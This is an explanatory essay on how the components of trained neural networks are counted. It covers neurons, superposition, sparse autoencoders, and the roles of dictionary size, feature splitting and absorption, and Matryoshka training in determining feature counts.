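# Counting and individuating the components of trained neural networks

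## What it means to count the parts of a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the network does its task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network by what goes on inside it, and nearly every explanation starts by dividing the network into pieces. Researchers have divided networks into neurons, features, circuits, modules and even agents. Each division yields a different number of pieces, and that number often depends as much on the researcher's settings as on the network.

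### Neurons, heads and layers

A network computes in layers. A simple layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and passes the new vector to the next layer. The vector at a layer for a particular input is called the activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one input to the next. A neuron is one entry of the vector just after the nonlinear function is applied.

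Most language models are transformers, a design summarized in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block brings in information from other tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each token's vector separately.

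Neurons were the obvious candidate parts, since engineers had put them there. There was also a mathematical argument for them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that scrambling the coordinates of a word's vector with an invertible matrix, then undoing the scrambling in the weights that follow, gives an identical network, so a single coordinate of that vector has no particular meaning. Neurons don't have this symmetry, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Early inspection was also encouraging. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers in the mid-2010s examined language networks neuron by neuron and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

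The size of a network depends on which parts are counted. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has more than two billion weights. It also has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), or 234 components if the unit is a whole attention head or a whole MLP block. Nobody disputes these figures, but they are all known before training begins, so they don't describe what the network learned.

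### Why the number of neurons is a poor count

Many neurons seem to have several functions, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They make a count of neurons less informative than it would be if each neuron had one function. In a well-known image model, one neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An earlier study by Geva and colleagues, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

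Features can still be counted when individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. If the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, but there are still two features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly explains polysemantic neurons, such as one that fires for both lipstick and wild boars, as a consequence of the freedom to change coordinates.

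Superposition is a more serious problem for counting. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced this in a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network multiplied its input by a matrix, multiplied the result by the same matrix transposed, added a bias, and set negative values to zero. When the features were nearly always present, training kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

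This works because neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature causes a false reading of only about 0.31 of its own strength on each neighbour. A negative bias removes readings that small, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. The two farther directions give negative readings, which the network sets to zero anyway. False readings become a problem only when several features are active together, so the arrangement is useful only for features that are rarely active.

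If each neuron holds one feature, n neurons hold only n features, but if some overlap is tolerable they can hold roughly exp(C·n), where C depends on how much overlap one accepts (*What are polysemantic neurons*). The number of neurons then sets no useful limit on the number of features. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, though they had chosen the number of features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a language model with a very large number of specialised neurons, only a few of which were active at a time, then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the specialised ones.

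During 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata (2026) re-examined InceptionV1, an early image classifier that had supplied some of the main evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. On Cammarata's account, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John".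 Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reported that Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models.

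Even if those who defend neurons as the units of a network are right, the number of neurons is a poor count of what the network does, because one job can take several neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing any one of the six changes almost nothing, but removing all six changes most predictions, so the group could be counted as six parts or as one part with spares. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts, against 3 per cent for a random baseline, so most of the model's behaviour does not yet have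 a candidate grouping.

### Three colours and three shapes

The usual tool for finding features in superposition is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, is a candidate feature that may not match anything the network uses. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the use of latents. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training.

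Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, uses an example to show that the data may not determine how many parts a network has. A network is given pictures of coloured shapes, each with one of three colours (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle). It represents each picture by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and every picture activates two of them. Another has nine latents, one for each combination, and every picture activates one. The direction of its "blue square" latent is the sum of the blue and square directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, and so does a combined set of all fifteen latents.

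Training tends to favour the nine-latent dictionary when the SAE has room for nine entries, even though the network in the example works with colours and shapes separately. The penalty used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adds up the lengths of the vectors that the active latents contribute. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and stand at right angles, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the six-latent dictionary. With the nine-latent dictionary, it is the length of the diagonal, √2, about 1.41. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain why larger SAEs learn compositions.

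Other data could distinguish the two dictionaries, such as a patch of blue with no shape, which the six-latent dictionary could represent and the nine-latent one could not. The gap between the counts also grows quickly. With a third property of three values, a dictionary with one latent per value needs nine latents, and one with a latent per combination needs twenty-seven. With ten properties of ten values each, the first needs a hundred and the second needs ten billion. In the extreme case, a dictionary has one latent for every item in the data, which makes it perfectly accurate but, as Smith notes, of no interest.

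The question "how many features are there?" has no answer until the person asking has settled three things, one of which is the kind of unit to count. "Feature" sometimes means a property of the input and sometimes the thing inside the network that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' terms "content" for the property and "vehicle" for what represents it. With six latents, a blue square is one content carried by two vehicles.

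A count also needs a rule for when two units are the same. Smith asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" are two concepts or one concept and a variation of it. The rule can be implicit, as when Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two positions in a sentence as two separate nodes. Shilov and colleagues use a numerical setting that controls the size of groups of neurons. They found no single value that suited every mechanism, so they ran their method with six values and pooled the results.

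Finally, the count depends on the threshold for treating a component as in use. Leask and colleagues call a latent active whenever its value is above zero, which is natural for an SAE, where most values are exactly zero. Neurons seldom have so many exact zeros. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, deleted the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, according to the summary by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. If that increase is small enough to ignore, the model uses about a twelfth of its neurons on a given input; otherwise, it uses nearly all of them.

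### Available, alive and active

Much confusion about how many features a model has comes from treating three different numbers as one. One is the dictionary size, which is the number of parts available. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses 64 latents for each of the 768 entries in an activation of the language model GPT-2 Small, which gives 49,152 latents per layer and 589,824 across twelve layers. Anyone could calculate these totals without examining the trained model.

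A part is alive if it is used at least as often as some chosen threshold. If the pictures never include a green triangle, eight latents are alive in the nine-latent dictionary and all six in the six-latent dictionary. Fewer still are active on any one input, and the average number active per input is called L0. Templeton and colleagues reported the total, the number alive and L0 for SAEs they trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. They called a latent dead if it never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

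| Latents available | Share dead | Latents alive (approx.) | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | under 300 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | under 300 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | under 300 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of available latents grows 32-fold and the number of live latents about 11-fold, while the number active on a token stays below the same limit. "Thirty-four million features" therefore describes the size of the dictionary. The number of live latents also depends on the test, since a latent for something that appears once in fifty million tokens would probably count as dead, and a longer sample could raise the live count but not lower it.

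A count of active latents also needs a stated scope. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 near 100 at each layer, yet between 10,700 and 31,100 latents received a nonzero score on a single example. These totals add up the latents across every layer and token of the example, and they include only latents whose activation differed between the original and altered inputs.

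### Canonical units and the price of a part

Many researchers have hoped that one division would prove to be the right one, so that the choices would not matter. Leask and colleagues call the units of such a division canonical, meaning that they are unique (no rival set does as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). The nine coloured shapes are complete for their data but not atomic. The six colours and shapes do better but are not quite unique, because adding any fixed vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions changes the directions but leaves their number and every sum the same.

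Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should look for a single true decomposition of a network. Biologists explain a nerve cell's firing by its ion channels and an animal's behaviour by its nerve cells, and the two explanations are compatible. In their view, the best way to divide a network depends on whether the purpose is to control it, predict how it will generalise or detect deception.

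Even when several divisions are legitimate, a longer list of parts may make an explanation worse or only more detailed. The ion-channel account names more parts than the nerve-cell account, and nobody considers it worse for that. Smith worries about lists that grow without adding insight. He recalls Funes, the Borges character with perfect memory and no power of abstraction, who gives every whole number its own name and so defeats the purpose of a number system. A dictionary with a separate entry for every coloured shape has a milder form of the same problem, because nothing in it records that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour.

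One way to compare accounts with different numbers of parts is by description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation under a chosen code. The six-latent account has a shorter dictionary but needs more latents to describe each picture than the nine-latent account does. Which account is shorter overall can depend on the code and the number of pictures.

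## How dictionary size changes the number of features

Some of the extra latents in a larger SAE dictionary carry information that a smaller dictionary missed, while others only divide or recombine information the smaller one already captured. The SAE's training objective helps explain both effects.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, multiplies it by a matrix E with one row per latent, adds a bias b, and sets negative results to zero:

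f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Each entry of f is the strength of one latent on this input, and most entries should be zero. The decoder multiplies f by a matrix D with one column per latent and adds another bias:

x̂ = Df + c

Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. An SAE with 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small has 128 directions for every dimension of the activation. Countless different sums would give the same activation, and the loss has to favour some of them over others:

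loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The sum of strengths is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Penalizing the number of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of strengths instead. Halving every strength and doubling every column of D would lower this penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, so researchers usually fix the columns at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its column. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the two versions have the same best solutions, apart from scaling.

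Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average over a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. All three favour explanations with few active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network's behaviour. The preference for few latents is the researcher's assumption.

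### Why the penalty favours narrow latents

The lower penalty that favoured the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes also arises in other cases. Dorrell argues that whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing in the direction of that input reconstructs it just as accurately with a smaller sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but using one combined latent instead of two allows another latent to be active.

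A small dictionary has few latents, so they tend to be broad. A larger dictionary can have narrower latents, and a broad one may disappear as narrower ones replace it, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues described a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that was replaced in a larger SAE by three latents: one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for encoded ASCII characters. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so the change from one latent to three came entirely from the SAE.

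On Dorrell's analysis, if a dictionary has enough latents, splitting can continue until every data point has its own, and the result is one of the best possible dictionaries. Fewer latents are enough if several activations lie on the same straight line out from the decoder's bias, because one latent can represent them all at different strengths. Activations very close to the bias need no latent. In one test, Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever became active, one for each arm. The number of useful latents is therefore limited, but the limit depends on the shape of the data and the sparsity penalty λ, not on how many concepts the network uses.

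Requiring strengths to be non-negative also affects the count. Dorrell shows that, when λ is small, a single quantity gets one latent if it is active less than half the time, and two latents pointing in opposite directions if it is active more often than that. Sun and colleagues had earlier found such opposed pairs among the most frequently active latents of SAEs for Gemma 2. The pairs vanished when they used an SAE that allowed negative strengths.

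Some splits make no sense to a human reader. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, a property with only two values. Their SAEs often spread this property over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no evident theme. The groups were more alike across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting did not fully explain them. They then built artificial data from two overlapping clouds of points. For any weight on the sparsity penalty, they could construct a large SAE with suitably random directions that had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, even with unlimited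 data. They add that this need not be a failure, since a two-valued property may not belong to the sparsest description of the model.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

If a larger dictionary only split the latents of a smaller one, the smaller one would cover the same features in less detail. Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens by moving latents between dictionaries. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of web text and the same sparsity penalty for all eight.

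| Dictionary size | Active per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls each time the dictionary grows, but by a smaller amount each time. The first 768 extra latents lower it by 0.50, and the last 49,152 lower it by 0.07. L0 hardly changes as the dictionary grows sixteenfold from 6,144 latents.

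In this method, called stitching, a researcher adds the contribution of a latent from the larger SAE to the output of the smaller one and checks whether the error falls. This works because an SAE's output is the sum of its latents' contributions and a bias. The two decoders have slightly different biases, so the stitched SAE uses a weighted average of them. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the stitched SAE is probably representing the same information twice.

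Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues matched each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar direction in the smaller one. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Adding a GPT-2 latent whose best match scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and adding one with a closer match tended to increase it. They called latents below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, the threshold was 0.4. Both thresholds came from exploratory analysis, and changing them would change how many latents count as novel.

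Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and the other 879 resembled latents already in it. Random variation in training is unlikely to account for so many novel latents, because 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7 when the two SAEs were the same size. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE scored only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE. The 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern on average, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some information altogether and held some in coarse form.

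Adding reconstruction latents to the small SAE would duplicate what is already there, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in instead. They linked each latent in the small SAE to every latent in the large one whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold. They then swapped each linked group as a whole, replacing its small-SAE latents with its large-SAE latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Swaps mainly increased sparsity, almost always lowering the number of active latents. Their effect on accuracy is less clear. The main text reports that swaps reduced the error on average, but the caption of an appendix plot says they generally increased it.

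In some groups, one latent in the small SAE corresponded to two narrower ones in the large SAE, as splitting would produce. In others, a single latent in the large SAE resembled several in the small one, which suggests that the larger dictionary had merged them.

### Meta-SAEs and the "Einstein" latent

If large dictionaries contain fused latents, researchers should be able to split them into parts. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries, or meta-latents, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries from about four meta-latents.

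One latent in the original dictionary, active on mentions of Albert Einstein, breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words beginning with R. A latent for Android breaks down less tidily, into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

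To check whether such breakdowns generally made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the original latent from five descriptions. It was right 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, so a breakdown only had to be roughly on topic to pass.

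The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore approximately sums of latents from a small one, so they are not atomic. A count of 49,152 includes many combinations of features that a smaller dictionary lists separately.

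The meta-SAE explains 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest presumably includes information specific to each latent, such as whatever a latent for Einstein carries beyond "German", "scientist" and "famous". The researchers chose the number of atoms, 2,304, and a meta-SAE is itself trained to favour sparsity, so this is not the true number.

Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size would give a complete list of indivisible features, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They suggest trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task. When they used a single latent to predict properties such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text, the best size varied by dataset. They studied only two models, and their SAEs were all much smaller than the largest ones trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

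### Feature absorption

Splitting leaves latents that do what their labels suggest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that seems to stand for words beginning with S. It identifies them well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score), but it does not activate on the word "short". Another latent, which is active on variants of "short", activates instead.

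The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a word's first letter from the activation. It points that way about a fifth as much as the main latent does, but it activates about five times as strongly on the word "short", so it supplies roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. After the "starts with S" part was removed from its direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the broader feature.

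Chanin and colleagues also proved that the sparsity penalty encourages this. In their proof, the general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child, which never occurs without the parent. Both are present with probability p, and the parent is present alone with probability q. Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The degree of absorption is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The child's latent contributes the child's direction plus δ times the parent's, and the parent's latent weakens to 1 − δ whenever the child is present.

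When both features are present, the parent latent contributes (1 − δ) of the parent's direction and the child latent contributes the remaining δ, so the reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. The total strength of the two latents is (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. When the parent is alone, it is 1. The average penalty is therefore

p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily from 2p + q with no absorption to p + q with full absorption. Training has a reason to increase δ and nothing in the reconstruction error to hold it back.

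Absorption can happen even when an SAE has no more latents than there are features. In an experiment with artificial data, researchers trained an SAE with four latents on activations generated from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate if the child was present, and the child's latent pointed in the sum of the two features' directions. When the parent's strength varied slightly, absorption was partial, with the parent's latent activating at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both features were present at full strength.

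Absorption and splitting distort a count differently. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both by the sets of inputs on which latents are active. In splitting, a broad latent's set is approximately the union of several narrower sets that barely overlap. In absorption, the parent's latent is inactive on part of the child's set. Splitting adds latents to the list, but a researcher can find and recombine them. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase l and another for words starting with a capital L, which together cover the letter.

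In their four-feature experiment, by contrast, the dictionary has the right number of entries, but a latent can be inactive when its feature is present. The parent feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each, so an input contained 0.40 features on average. With full absorption, the parent's latent is active on only 20 per cent of inputs, and L0 falls to 0.35. In a language model, absorption also makes it easy to undercount the latents that represent "starts with S". The full count includes the main "starts with S" latent and every word-specific latent that has absorbed part of the feature, but a label such as "short" doesn't indicate that its latent also represents the first letter.

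Measuring either effect requires thresholds. To count splits, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on one latent, then two, then three, and counted another split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For absorption, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the relevant latents were inactive. They counted such a word only if one other latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect than any other when ablated. This misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so they regard their rates as underestimates. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

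Dorrell reached a stronger conclusion by studying optimal dictionaries. An optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is, unless their directions are identical, because some small change would always lower the loss. Splitting resolves this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption keeps "dog" but restricts it to dogs not covered by a breed latent. In both cases the categories no longer overlap, so Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with one leftover category.

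Dorrell checked the underlying condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text that resembled the training data. Dorrell did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which was rare in English text, was active on so much of the French text that it became the parent of another latent. An ordinary SAE therefore avoids strict hierarchies by construction, so their absence from its dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks them.

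### Matryoshka SAEs

Since the trouble comes from the training objective, researchers have tried changing it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 must rebuild the activation by themselves, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole set. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

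loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. A BatchTopK rule limits how many are active, and a small extra term discourages dead latents.

The Matryoshka loss penalizes absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, a separate "Lily" latent appeared and the general one stopped responding to the name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the "Lily" latent may fall outside the smallest dictionary. If the general latent did not respond to "Lily" either, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those activations badly, and the loss would rise. Bussmann and colleagues found that a 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female names with no gaps.

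They then compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active per token. The absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The BatchTopK SAE needed three latents on average to capture a first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions but only 42 per cent in the Matryoshka ones, so the Matryoshka latents had less in common with one another. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well, explaining 70 per cent of their variance instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

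The Matryoshka loss is now used in standard tools. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models use it, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

The researcher still chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and the choice affects the result. When Bussmann and colleagues used three levels instead of five, the SAE behaved more like an ordinary one, with more absorption. With ten levels, absorption fell slightly further, but the latents became harder to interpret and the language model performed worse on the reconstructed activations. A Matryoshka SAE therefore lets researchers count general and specific latents in one dictionary, but the method doesn't determine how many levels of generality there are.

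The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE also cause a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). An SAE with too few latents for the features in its data tends to mix correlated features into one latent, and the innermost level is such an SAE. Hedging adds some of the child feature to what the parent latent detects, while absorption subtracts some, so changing how much each level counts in the loss can balance the two errors. A Matryoshka SAE with a compound multiplier of about 0.75 on its levels beat both the standard version and an ordinary SAE on three benchmarks, including the one for splitting.

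*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, in which the parent latent is inactive, from soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child's activation grows. Matryoshka training reduces hard absorption, but soft absorption can still occur. Counting active latents would miss soft absorption, because a weakened parent still counts as active. The study suggests that a less sparse SAE whose parents and children behave consistently could be more useful than a sparser one without that structure.

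### Predicting when latents merge

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the sparsity penalty at which one general latent should replace a family of specific ones. They call this absorption too, but it is close to the reverse of what happens to "short".

Take fruit as the parent and apple, banana and pear as the children. Each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a distinctive part with squared length α², and all the distinctive parts are at right angles. Suppose that k children are present at once and that each active latent costs λ. Giving every child its own latent rebuilds the activation exactly and costs λk. Using the parent latent alone costs only λ, but it loses the distinctive parts, which adds an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

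λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the penalty threshold for merging is 0.5 when two children occur together and about 0.31 when five do. When only one child occurs at a time, no penalty is high enough to cause merging, because one specific latent incurs the same penalty as one general latent and is more accurate. Members of a family that often appear together are therefore the most likely to merge into a single entry, while mutually exclusive ones, such as a comma and a full stop at the same position, should stay separate if the dictionary has room.

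In simulated data, the switch between the two strategies came within 15 per cent of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. That check compared the losses of the same two strategies on sampled inputs, so it tests the formula's averaging more than it tests what training does. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

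The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is more mixed. The researchers preregistered a test requiring a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and the degree of merging, but found +0.41. They traced this to the number of children in each family and devised another measure comparing how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. They settled on that measure using one set of word families, then applied it to families they had not yet examined and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Because these families were new, this is a fair test of the revised measure, though only on one small model. The researchers also say their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, so a low first-letter absorption rate neither supports nor contradicts it.

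Results about the best possible dictionary apply to a real SAE only if training gets close to it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained from different starting points on artificial data with known features. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged a parent and child in the way theory describes. Most reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but few of their latents matched a true feature, so low reconstruction error is not enough to show that latents correspond one for one to the features in the data. The four-latent SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained did reach the absorbed solution, so the outcome seems to depend on the set-up.

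## Whether features have a number of their own

Researchers choose the dictionary size, but a network could still have a definite number of features that a good enough tool would find. In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) asked whether activations contain more or fewer features than dimensions. If there are more, an SAE is the natural tool, but researchers must choose its dictionary size and sparsity setting. They can't check these choices directly in a real network, because nobody knows its features. They can check them on artificial data, where they plant the features themselves.

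### Planted features and the correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 features with orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature was present on 34.5 per cent of inputs and the rarest on 5 per cent, and the features were randomly correlated with one another. An average of 11 features were present on each input, so the true L0 was 11. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

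The SAE learned the planted features exactly when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but other latents mixed several features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features.

A smaller experiment with five features shows how the mixing happens. On average, two features were present at a time, and the first feature tended to appear alongside each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct answer, set L0 to 1.8 instead of 2, and trained it. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When L0 is too low for an SAE to use a separate latent for a feature that often appears with others, it does better on average by including a little of that feature in the others' latents. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were present, their latents picked up a negative amount of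 it. By the same process, a latent for French poetry in a language model might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

These mixtures lower the reconstruction error. In the 50-feature experiment, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had one of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

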